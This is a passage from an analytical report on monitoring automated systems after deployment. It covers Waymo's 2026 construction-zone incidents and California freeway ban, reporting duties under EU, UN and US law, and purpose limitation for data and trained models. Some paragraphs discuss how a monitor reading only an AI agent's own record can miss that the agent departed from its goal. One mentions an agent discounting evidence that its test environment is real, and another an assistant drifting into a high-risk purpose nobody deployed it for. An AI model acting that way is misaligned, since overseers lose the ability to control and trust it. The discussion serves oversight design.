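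Marín and Chaudhary report only calculations with assumed numbers, not measured tests. One calculation shows a weakness in RiskGate's forecasts. An index that averages three safety limits predicts trouble after 1,219 more operations, although the agent would break one of those limits after about 181. The Hong Kong study was small, but it did test its controls on a running agent.

### Whether an agent's own record is enough

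Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that a system's internal record sometimes cannot show whether the system still serves its authorised goal. They define the record as everything the system can read, including its inputs, outputs and logs.

One example is a coding agent that has to update service A, which it reaches through an alias. In one run the alias leads to A. In another it leads to service B, but the agent receives exactly the same responses. The records of the two runs are therefore identical, although only the first run achieved the goal. A monitor that reads only these records must give both runs the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same records does not help, but a verified identity for the service would distinguish the two runs.

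The logic is sound, but the argument assumes that two such runs are possible. Li and colleagues accept that this has to be shown for each deployment. Two real services will often respond differently somewhere, and for some tasks, such as checking a formal proof, the record can contain everything needed.

The wording of the purpose also affects whether compliance can be checked from records. If the Hong Kong agent may email clients whom the database lists as consenting, the database and the log are enough to check whether it complied. If it may email only clients who really consented, those records are not enough, because a clerk could have ticked the wrong box. Tern's taxis have the same problem when they misread a speed sign, so Tern also consults the city's register.

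The other premise is that the monitor reads only the internal record. Tern can change that by connecting the monitor to an outside source, but this helps only if the source is reliable and its errors are independent of the agent's.

Li and colleagues also set a very high standard for certification, which means being right about every permitted run. A monitor that falls short may still catch most departures. But to find out how many, a company needs some correct answers from another source, just as Tern needs people to review video for pedestrians that its taxis missed.

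The paper's title refers to human judgment, but the proof does not require it, since a database could supply the missing fact. The argument involves people because Li and colleagues define the goal as a standard set by an authorised person or institution. That is a reasonable view of who may decide what an agent is for, but having that authority does not make people good at checking the agent's work. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

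An independent check can be useful even when an agent's record contains some evidence of its real situation. Suppose a company tests whether an agent can break into computer systems. The agent's instructions say the setting is simulated, but a configuration mistake has connected it to the internet. The agent might come across signs that the systems are real and discount them because of its instructions. An independent check of the connection before the test would expose the mistake without relying on the agent's judgement.

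Outside checks take time, so a company has to decide how far apart to place them. Li and colleagues assume that each unit of work, such as one cycle of editing and testing code, is correct with probability at least p if all the earlier units were correct. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch at τ or above, the longest stretch between checks is:

L = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

With p at 95%, a target of 50% allows 13 units between checks, while a target of 90% allows two. The lower target may be acceptable for code changes that the agent can still undo. Nobody can recall an email from a client's inbox, so the Hong Kong firm needs a check before every send, regardless of the formula.

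## Reporting departures and ordering corrections

When a monitor detects that one of Tern's taxis has driven into a coned-off lane, at first only Tern knows about it. Tern wants to prevent a crash, but it loses fares for every day its taxis stay parked, and its own engineers wrote the faulty software. Regulators therefore add their own oversight to the company's checks. The company finds a departure, reports it to an authority and corrects it, and the authority decides whether the approval still holds.

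### What companies must report, and how fast

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the European Union. It defines in-service monitoring as data from the manufacturer and other sources about how safely the system performs on the road. In-service reporting covers only the data that the manufacturer passes on. The table compares the regulation's reporting duties with those in other laws.

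| Rule | What the company reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022 | Critical occurrences, such as a crash with injuries | Approval and market surveillance authorities | Without delay |
| The same regulation | Safety problems that the manufacturer has to remedy | Approval and market surveillance authorities | Within a month |
| The same regulation | Safety performance in general | Approval authority | Every year |
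| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | Critical and significant occurrences | Approval authority | In short-term and periodic reports |
| US crash-reporting order, as amended in 2025 | Crashes with a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment | NHTSA | Within five days |
| US recall rules | Safety defects | NHTSA | Within five working days of deciding that there is a defect |
| California's long-standing testing rules | Collisions that cause damage, injury or death | California DMV | Within ten days |
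| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Market surveillance authority | Within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases |

Several of these rules require a report only after a collision or an injury. If a driverless car passes between cones at speed and hits nobody, neither the US crash order nor California's collision rule requires a report. The recall rules cover the underlying fault, but the five-day reporting deadline begins only when the company decides that its cars have a safety defect, and it may investigate for weeks first.

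A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send a manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule, whether or not anyone was hurt.

The AI Act calls in-service monitoring "post-market monitoring". The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, but only ten if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties will barely apply to cars, which the type-approval laws cover. They will matter more for systems such as hiring tools, where the Act also counts a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights as a serious incident. Such a breach is much harder to notice than a crash, so the provider may never learn of it and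 the 15 days may never start.

### UN Regulation No. 185

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement then starts its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and has to give its reasons if it cannot. The June vote therefore placed no new duty on Waymo.

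Regulation No. 185 has not yet taken effect either. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) told the parties to the 1958 agreement that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them objected within six months. That period runs until the end of January 2027, and the regulation would enter into force on the day of its adoption. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier estimate of about a month, but the notice is the legal document. A country that objects will not be bound, even if the others go ahead. Officials are already preparing for adoption. On 15 October, they held the first workshop on applying the two texts, chaired by Canada, France and Japan.

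The regulation relies heavily on oversight after approval. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the texts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service reporting than on strict tests with pass marks. The manufacturer must let auditors examine its safety management, and its vehicles must record safety data. It must also report what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* calls "critical and significant occurrences", which creates a feedback loop to the regulator.

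Much of the detail is in a separate guidance document. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a May draft with reporting templates and thresholds for deciding when an occurrence is critical. The guidance creates no new obligations, so a manufacturer that departs from it has not necessarily broken the regulation.

How to report driving outside the ODD is less settled. In September, a British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) still included questions about what a vehicle should record after an ODD exit and what the manufacturer should report once the vehicle has reached a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. A vehicle can record only the exits it detects, so an authority will get the most complete reports from the systems that detect exits best. If a manufacturer reports few exits, its system may rarely leave the ODD, or its monitor may often miss exits.

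The European Commission has been looking for indicators that could warn authorities earlier. In October it presented a test of two candidates on data from SHRP2, a large US study of human drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, an analyst would correctly identify the crash about 88% of the time using the distance to the vehicle ahead, and 83% of the time using the time remaining before a collision.

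But an authority needs to know whether a fleet will have more crashes next year, which is harder to determine. A car that enters a closed lane could also score well on both indicators, because an empty lane has no vehicle ahead to get close to.

### Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026 shows how the outer loop works in practice and how slow it is. The company had tested on California freeways since at least August 2024. In November 2025 it began taking passengers onto freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Walford, 2026, *No Mo' Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*).

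The first incidents in the recall report came five months later in Phoenix. On 11 April a car drove past ramp-closure signs and entered a planned construction area. The same thing happened five more times on 19 April, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes where work was under way.

Waymo then paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Miami. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), it called the problem "an area of improvement" and stressed that the restriction was voluntary.

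On 8 June the company decided on a recall, its second in just over a month, after the one for flooded roads. NHTSA (2026) dates Waymo's report to 12 June, within the five working days allowed. The recall covered 3,871 driving systems. The remedy was a software update, which Waymo began to install on 16 June, together with extra operating procedures, and no car had to go to a workshop. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June. Passenger rides returned in late July, as Holt (2026) reported on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

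Despite the correction, Waymo's cars were involved in at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them to clear the road ahead. One patrol car moved across to block it, and the Waymo changed lanes and slowed down. A video of the encounter spread widely.

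On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. The order became public six days later. In a statement to KQED, quoted in *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), the department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the company's cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the incidents of 18 May.

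| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first incident |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | One car enters a closed area in Phoenix | 0 |
| 19 April | Five more entries in Phoenix | 8 |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area | 37 |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall | 58 |
| 16 June | The software update begins | 66 |
| 29 July | Press reports the return of freeway rides | 109 |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on Route 101 | 208 |
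| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways | 214 |

To return to the freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can recognise and safely handle roadworks, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain (ODD). *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the department will review the company's corrections and keep the restriction if it still finds deficiencies. The department has set no date for a decision.

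The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Claims Journal has since reported another Waymo recall, over closed freeway lanes and traffic directed by hand.

### Failing to see a closure and choosing to enter it

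In its June recall report, Waymo left open whether the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. This matters because each fault needs a different correction.

A car that does not recognise the closure needs better perception or information from another source. The road authority knew about the Phoenix closures in advance, so a map could have included them. A car that recognises the closure but enters anyway because another vehicle is approaching fast instead needs a restraint that its planning software cannot override.

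Replaying a car's recorded sensor data through its software usually shows engineers whether it entered closed lanes because its perception failed or because its priorities were wrong. If the software labelled the lanes as closed but still planned a route through them, the priorities were wrong. If it never applied the label, perception failed. In that case, the engineers can add the label by hand and run the scene again. If the software still plans a route through the lanes, it has both faults, and fixing perception alone would leave the priorities fault to appear later.

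This test depends on software that produces a separate label for a closure. Some newer driving systems use one AI model for the whole task, from camera images to steering. In October, Japan warned the UN group working on the regulation that such end-to-end systems make it difficult to reproduce an accident or find its root cause. An investigator may find no step at which the model recorded that a lane was closed. A manufacturer could still correct the behaviour with more training, but would have more trouble explaining to an authority why the correction should work.

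The traffic break on Interstate 280 does not clearly fit either cause. It had no cones and would not have appeared in a list of planned roadworks. A car has to recognise from the patrol cars' movements that it must stay behind them, so even a perfect fix for construction zones might have made no difference. The DMV's conditions therefore go beyond the June recall and include emergency vehicles and other situations that the cars are supposed to handle.

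### What each layer of monitoring caught

Between them, the checks on Waymo's cars caught most of these problems eventually. The table sets out what each one did.

| Layer | What it caught | What it missed or caught late |
|---|---|---|
| Perception in the car | Possibly some of the closures | The closures that the software failed to recognise |
| Restraint in the car | Nothing in these incidents | All 13 entries in April and May |
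| Waymo's fleet monitoring | The incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area | The nationwide pause came after the second group |
| Waymo's tests of its correction | Unknown | The incidents in October and November |
| Federal recall reporting | The fault, its possible causes and the number of systems | The report came two months after the first incident |
| Police on the road | The car at the traffic break, as it happened | Closures with no officer present |
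| State permit | The repeated failures | The ban came seven months after the first incident |

The first two rows are unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a recall report lists failures and omits cars that recognised a closure and stayed out of it. Readers therefore cannot calculate from the report how often the safeguards succeeded.

The entries were clustered, which suggests a simple improvement. Of the 13 entries in April and May, 12 happened on two days, and in November three cars entered the same closure. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place. If several minutes pass between cars, the company can close that stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as the first car enters it. This would not protect anyone from the first car, but it could reduce the number of cars in an incident from seven to one or two. Waymo did something similar when it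 altered its maps after the April flood.

Clusters also complicate the statistics because the cumulative-sum test assumes that events are independent. It would count seven cars in one closure as seven pieces of evidence about the violation rate, when they may be closer to one. It is safer for a company to record both cars and closures, because it could overreact to a single badly marked closure if it counts only cars, and take too long to notice a real fault if it counts only closures.

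The return to the freeway in the summer was the weakest step. Waymo judged that its update had worked, but the autumn incidents showed that it had not worked well enough. To be 95% confident that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, the company would need about 3,000 separate closures with no entries. It could collect many of them with a specialist behind the wheel, who would take over if the car headed for the cones, and add simulated closures for rare layouts. The conditions the DMV has announced contain no such figure. Without one, Waymo does not know how much evidence will be enough, and the public cannot tell whether the standard has slipped under pressure to reopen the freeways.

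Federal officials may eventually say more about what good performance looks like. In July, NHTSA began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance for automated driving, which may have chapters on work zones, safety cases and in-service data, among other topics. The comment period runs until July 2027, so the guidance is unlikely to help with the present decision.

### Waymo's reply and its safety record

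Waymo answered the ban by pointing out that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It called them "largely isolated incidents" and promised to work with the DMV. Its cars still make more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. The company says that over the miles its cars have driven without a person at the wheel, they have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers.

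These figures are a serious argument in Waymo's favour. If they hold on freeways too, a passenger who switches to a human-driven car because of the ban takes a greater risk. Others will stay with Waymo and take longer routes through city streets, with more pedestrians and junctions. A regulator that considers only the risk to construction workers could make travel more dangerous overall.

But an average over all miles is a poor measure of risk in a rare situation. At half a million trips a week, the 13 entries in April and May would amount to about one in 335,000 trips. Even if each entry had carried a high risk of killing someone, the average would hardly have changed until somebody died. Most of those trips never came near a closed freeway lane, so the rate of entry among cars that did must have been much higher. The useful comparison is with human drivers who meet the same closures, and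 Waymo's general figures do not include it.

The risk also falls on different people. Passengers choose to ride in a Waymo and benefit from its low crash rate, but a worker repairing the road behind a row of cones did not choose the risk and depends on every driver staying on the other side.

Such a record would raise the same difficulty under European law. The EU regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle "in comparable transportation services and situations". An authority that stressed the word "overall" would probably accept Waymo's figures, but one that stressed "situations" could ask how human drivers behave at a lane closure and might reach the opposite verdict. California's test of an imminent hazard avoids this problem, because the department could act on one dangerous behaviour without weighing it against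 everything the cars do well.

That makes the Californian test better suited to stopping a specific departure quickly, but less suited to deciding whether a system should be on the road at all, because almost any driver, human or machine, has some recurring fault.

### Public roads as a laboratory

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026), which appeared in the same week that California's order became public, criticises reliance on such corrections more broadly. It examines EU Regulation 2022/1426 and argues that traditional vehicle approval cannot certify automated driving, because nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory how these systems will behave on real roads.

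Eriksson, of Lund University, starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's account of why algorithms are opaque, which gives much the same reasons as the Etzionis did. Eriksson adds that a driving system's behaviour also emerges from its encounters with other road users and the physical world, so even someone who could read every line of its software would not know what it will do.

According to Eriksson, the regulation deals with this by changing what approval means. It confines each system to an operational design domain. It uses scenarios to test how the whole vehicle behaves, whereas older rules tested each component's mechanism. It also moves much of the checking onto public roads and into the years after sale, so testing a vehicle is no longer separate from deploying it. Eriksson concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty, and that regulators and manufacturers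 instead keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the vehicles are on the market, making the public subjects of an endless experiment.

The regulators' own explanations support much of this description. In the recitals to the 2022 regulation, the Commission says that performance tests are not enough because automated driving systems are complex. It therefore also requires documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime, as well as data from vehicles in use. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) similarly describes the UN's approach as "safety assurance" in place of explicit performance metrics.

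Regulators have good reasons to approve automated cars before resolving every uncertainty. Tern would need 300 million miles of driving to show that its fatality rate is low enough, and no test track could supply that. Some hazards also appear only when a large fleet drives on ordinary roads. Before April, Waymo had tested on freeways for at least 20 months and carried passengers on them for about five, and its cars still entered closed ramps. A fixed test also has the weakness that a manufacturer can train its system to pass it. Waiting to resolve every uncertainty would in effect mean approving nothing, and if automated cars really are safer, people would die as a result.

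Deployment resembles an experiment, but that does not settle whether it is wrong. New human drivers also learn on public roads among people who never agreed to it. The resemblance does suggest asking the regulators for safeguards like those in a medical trial. In a trial, an independent committee watches the results, and the researchers write down beforehand which results would make them stop. Volunteers know that they are taking part and can leave.

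Road workers cannot leave, so the other protections matter more. Before approval, an authority could decide how many entries into closed lanes would suspend a permit, and how many closures a corrected fleet must pass before it returns to service. It could also require and publish reports of such entries, even when nobody is hurt. The UN regulation's reference to "significant occurrences" may be a step in this direction, depending on the thresholds in the guidance.

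A fixed limit would have drawbacks. The first limit chosen would probably be wrong, and a company close to it would have a reason to classify a doubtful event as something else, so the authority would need access to the recorded data to check. Even so, a limit of five entries, for example, would have taken Waymo's cars off the freeways on 19 April, before any of them reached the cones in the Bay Area.

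## Using a system for a new purpose

Sometimes a company wants its system to do something the original approval didn't cover. Tern might send its taxis onto the freeway, use their cameras to look for potholes, or sell its pedestrian detector to a shop that wants to count customers. How much of the old evidence remains useful depends on what changes.

| Change | Example | Evidence that still holds | New evidence needed |
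|---|---|---|---|
| The same task in wider conditions | The taxis carry passengers on the freeway | Results for the old streets | Tests in the new conditions |
| A new task for the same system | The taxis' cameras look for potholes | Driving tests, if the driving stays the same | Whether the new task is acceptable, and whether the cameras are good enough for it |
| Reuse by someone else | A shop counts customers with Tern's detector | Very little, because the shop has different cameras and lighting | Nearly everything, including whether the detector's training data may serve this use |

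If Tern applies for permission, an authority can examine the plan. A purpose can also change by small steps, without anyone making an application.

### Function creep

Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep", but according to *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021), nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". Each step looks like a small extension, but the system ends up doing something different in kind, and people can reasonably object that they never had a chance to debate the change.

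Suppose Tern keeps its street video for a day so that engineers can check the driving. It then starts keeping the video for a month to settle insurance claims. Next it gives the police a clip of a robbery, and a year later it lets them search the whole archive. Each step differs little from the one before, but together they turn the taxis into a surveillance network. Tern would notice this only if it compared each step with the original purpose, just as it has to compare hard braking with a fixed baseline.

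According to Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Koops recommends that the people responsible for a system regularly assess what it does and discuss how it might creep. If it has crept, Koops says they should explain why the change fits what the system is supposed to do and, where necessary, make the change more acceptable.

Kornweitz objects that this treats creep as an exception, when algorithmic systems are built for repurposing. For example, a system that controls workers' access to a site can easily start to track their attendance. That is a good reason to expect creep and schedule reviews for it, but a reviewer still needs to know the original purpose to compare it with the current use.

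Another of Kornweitz's examples is harder to fit under Koops's definition. The UN World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, a data company with ties to US intelligence. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies. The programme said that Palantir had no access to personal data, so the system's activity had not changed, but the workers were still in danger. A company should therefore review a new partnership before announcing it, rather than waiting until data transfers begin.

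### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act requires a provider to assess a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and to repeat this conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

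In one hypothetical case in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its staff then use the software to choose employees for promotion, feed it attendance records and performance reviews, and add a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it, but it is less clear whether smaller changes would be. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Both companies supported or commented on the series, and both have an interest in which changes count as substantial.

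| Change to the hiring software | Why it might count | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | It affects a wider group of people | The software and the type of data stay the same |
| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups | This is routine maintenance |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Different people reach the shortlist | The vendor supplied these settings for customers to adjust |
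| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Accuracy may change a lot | The first assessment may have planned for it |

CERRE summarises a rule of thumb from EU guidance on product law, under which a modification is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and so calls for new protective measures. The manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on anything the modification does not affect.

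The outcome depends on which uses the provider foresaw in the first assessment, so providers have to choose how broadly to write it. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but saves work later. For this to be fair, providers should have to test the whole range of uses they claim. A provider that lists "all retail jobs" after testing only on cashiers has named the other jobs without testing them.

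The company that changes a system may not be the one that built it. Under *Article 25* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The same applies to anyone who changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a firm that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general chatbot becomes the tool's provider, even if it never alters the chatbot.

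The original provider must then supply technical documents, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. But it doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The firm with the chatbot could therefore take on a provider's duties without getting the information it needs to fulfil them, so it should read the supplier's terms before it starts building.

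Article 25 also assumes that a person chooses the new purpose. CERRE describes a general assistant that gains the ability to plan and use tools, then does work that contributes to a high-risk purpose nobody deployed it for. It is unclear who would be responsible. A company could at least set its monitor to raise an alarm the first time an agent opens a folder of job applications.

### Extending an approval, and approving changes in advance

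Under the EU's 2018 general type-approval regulation for vehicles, a manufacturer must report any change to the details on file to the authority that granted the approval. The authority can record a minor change as a revision. If the change requires further inspections or tests, the authority must extend the approval, and if the change is too great for an extension, the manufacturer must apply for a new approval. The Dutch authority judged, for example, that Tesla's smaller speed offset required no amendment.

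This gives the authority a say in each reported change, but it can be slow for software that changes every few weeks. US medical-device law allows an alternative. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration has had explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

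Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on scans from new hospitals, provided that each version finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set. A version that finds 94% would fall outside the plan, and so would one that recommends treatment, because that is a new task. Similarly, under the AI Act, a change to a system that keeps learning in service is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment.

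Advance approval works well for the first change in Tern's table, the same task in somewhat wider conditions, because engineers can define success beforehand. But a plan covers only one product, and a change to that product may affect another. In CERRE's example, a hospital uses System A to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. System C, from a different vendor, monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses looser alarm thresholds for those System A rated low-risk.

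Suppose an update follows its plan and makes System A more accurate for elderly patients. System A now puts 12 patients in every 100 into the high-risk group instead of 20. As a result, eight patients in every 100 get looser alarms on the ward, and nobody has tested System C with the new ratings. A plan should therefore name the systems that use the product's output, so that someone can test them again.

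### Purpose limitation for personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies purpose limitation to personal data, which is information about identifiable people. An organisation must state specific, explicit and legitimate purposes when it collects the data, and may not process the data in a way incompatible with those purposes.

In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), Biega and Finck examined whether these duties restrain systems that profile people or make recommendations. They concluded that meeting the duty to state a purpose is largely a matter of skilled drafting. Regulators consider "improving user experience" too vague, but a streaming company could probably satisfy them by writing "provide personalized video recommendations" instead, without changing its practices.

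The GDPR's ban on incompatible use is a stronger constraint. For example, a shop that collects addresses for billing cannot use them to recommend products by location. But the ban has exceptions for scientific research and statistics, and a company can also ask people to consent to a new use. Biega and Finck doubt that people understand what they are agreeing to. They also found almost no way for an outsider to check whether a company's stated purposes match what it does.

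One proposal is to make purposes measurable. A company that says it wants to improve its service could name the feature it wants to improve and how it will measure the improvement. Two purposes might then be compatible if their measures rise together. For example, an outdoor shop might find that ratings of hiking gear also help it recommend hiking clothes.

Checking whether the two measures rise together works for boots and jackets, but it cannot be the only test. A model that detects depression might also predict insurance claims, so it would pass this test. That correlation would make the model attractive to an insurer and harmful to the customer. Compatibility must also depend on what people expected and how the new use affects them.

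Machine learning also makes it harder to tell when the purpose changes. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, treat training, validating and applying a model as separate stages, each of which may bring a new purpose. A shop that collected addresses for deliveries therefore cannot assume that it may use them to train a recommendation model. Such mistakes are expensive to undo, because removing one person's data from a trained model often means retraining it from scratch.

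### Purpose limitation for trained models

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier want to extend purpose limitation from data to models. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, a 2024 preprint published in a law journal in 2025, they imagine a university hospital that trains a model to detect depression from recorded speech. Patients volunteer their recordings and medical records to improve psychiatric care, and the hospital anonymises both the data and the model.

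The hospital then passes the model to an insurance company, which runs it on calls to its hotline and charges more to people who sound depressed. An employer could screen job applicants the same way. If the hospital shared the anonymised recordings instead, the insurer could train its own model.

The GDPR protects the patients' recordings until the hospital anonymises them, and it applies again when the insurer scores a particular caller, but it does not cover the transfer of an anonymous model between these points. The caller can in theory refuse consent to the scoring, but may then get no insurance. The insurer could also build the model into a larger one that never stores or displays a diagnosis, so the caller would have trouble finding out that the model was used.

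The gap is somewhat narrower than this suggests. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. The GDPR would still apply to the model if someone could extract the patients' data from it. But Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier are mainly concerned with people who were never in the training data. The model can be used on anyone whose voice an insurer can record, so the patients' consent is not enough to decide whether that is acceptable.

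Before the final text of the AI Act was public, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier objected that it regulates particular uses and does not treat the transfer of a model as a risk. The final Act does classify hiring tools and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk, so the insurer or employer would have duties such as managing risks and providing human oversight. The provider of such a system also has to document why any personal data in its training set were originally collected. But these duties don't require the new use to match that reason. In a talk in June 2025, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff still said that neither law covers the reuse of trained models.

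Their central rule is that an organisation may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. It would work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer traces the original purpose of the data, even if the data are now anonymous, and checks that the model's purpose fits it.
2. The developer states the model's purpose and assesses what else people could do with the model, including uses that the developer does not intend.
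3. If any of those uses would be high-risk, the developer registers the model with a public authority, which lists it in an open database.
4. A developer who wants to publish a registered model for anyone to download waits for the authority's decision. The authority may insist on hosted access, in which outsiders send queries to the model but never receive a copy.

The stated purpose would bind everyone who later uses, modifies or republishes the model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest that the EU's AI Office could supervise the scheme, using the database that the AI Act already requires for high-risk systems.

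### Useful reuse, vague purposes and hidden copies

Critics of purpose limitation argue that data become valuable through repeated reuse. Biega and Finck mention recordings from voice-controlled devices, which can help train software that predicts a speaker's health. The researchers who exposed the bias in the US health algorithm also used its data for a purpose its owners had not planned.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that patients will volunteer for research more readily if they can trust that the results will be used only for research. That is plausible, but they offer no measurements. Their rule could also stop a charity from using the depression model on a crisis line, if the patients had agreed only to hospital research. On their project website, they give a looser version of the rule, which requires only that the purpose of the training data be "compatible" with that of the model.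 This version would probably allow the charity's use, but it also brings back the flexible test that they criticise in the GDPR. An authority that could approve exceptions and publish its reasons would be a better way to allow valuable reuse than leaving the judgement to whoever wants the model.

A developer might also write a purpose so broad that it rules nothing out. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's own example of a purpose, "medical care", could cover both diagnosing depression and deciding which patients a private clinic turns away. They want a supervisory authority to judge the purpose instead of relying on the provider's description. Regulators have rejected vague purposes before; in 2014 the Dutch data regulator ruled that "the provision of the Google service" was not specific enough. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems also discourage broad descriptions. But general-purpose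 models have no narrow purpose to state, so the rule would have to apply to the products that companies build on them.

The hardest problem is detecting a copied model. An insurer can run it on a private computer, and an authority that sees only the final prices may never discover it. If the hospital hosted the model and gave customers access to it, the hospital could see who was sending queries and cut off a customer that submitted thousands of hotline calls, but it would not see what a legitimate customer did with the answers. Once a copy is outside the hospital's control, the best remaining check is to make the user prove where the model came from. An inspector could ask an insurer for the origin of every model in its pricing system. This would catch careless companies more often than dishonest ones, but it would make using an undocumented model risky for any insurer that expects inspections.

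### Tern's freeway plan and its street video

Tern now has two proposals to consider. Its operations team wants to add a freeway with a 100 km/h limit, and its sales team wants to sell the police a continuous feed from the taxis' outside cameras. Westhaven is an invented city, assumed here to follow EU vehicle rules and UK data law.

| Check | Adding the freeway | Selling the video |
|---|---|---|
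| Is the purpose acceptable? | A short review, because the task is the same but road workers now share the risk | A full review before any other work |
| Driving tests | New tests at higher speeds | None |
| Vehicle approval | At least an extension | None, if the cars stay the same |
| Data law | Little that is new | A lawful basis and a permitted route to reuse |
| Monitoring | New limits and a separate baseline | A record of who receives which video, and why |

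The higher speed on the freeway affects almost every limit. With a one-second reaction and braking at 3.5 m/s², a taxi at 100 km/h needs about 138 metres to stop on a wet road, compared with 41 metres at 50 km/h. At 138 metres, a road worker 1.7 metres tall appears about 12 pixels high. For the city, Tern required the detector to find people 27 pixels high, so the old tests do not show that it is good enough for the freeway.

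The component that keeps taxis out of closed lanes also has to act sooner, because braking alone takes about 110 metres from 100 km/h, four times as far as in the city. Tern needs safe places for taxis to stop as well, because a taxi that halts in a freeway lane is in much more danger than one beside a kerb.

Tern should therefore apply for an extension and start with a specialist behind the wheel, in dry weather and daylight. Before the first trip, it should agree with the authority how many closures the taxis must pass and how many entries into closed lanes would end the trial. Waymo's return to the freeways shows why they should agree on these figures before a failure. Tern should also count freeway violations separately, as it would for a new district.

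The video sale would set off none of the taxis' alarms, because the taxis would still drive the same streets at the same speeds, within every limit in Tern's table. But they would be serving a purpose that nobody approved. Tern has to catch this change in its contracts and data records.

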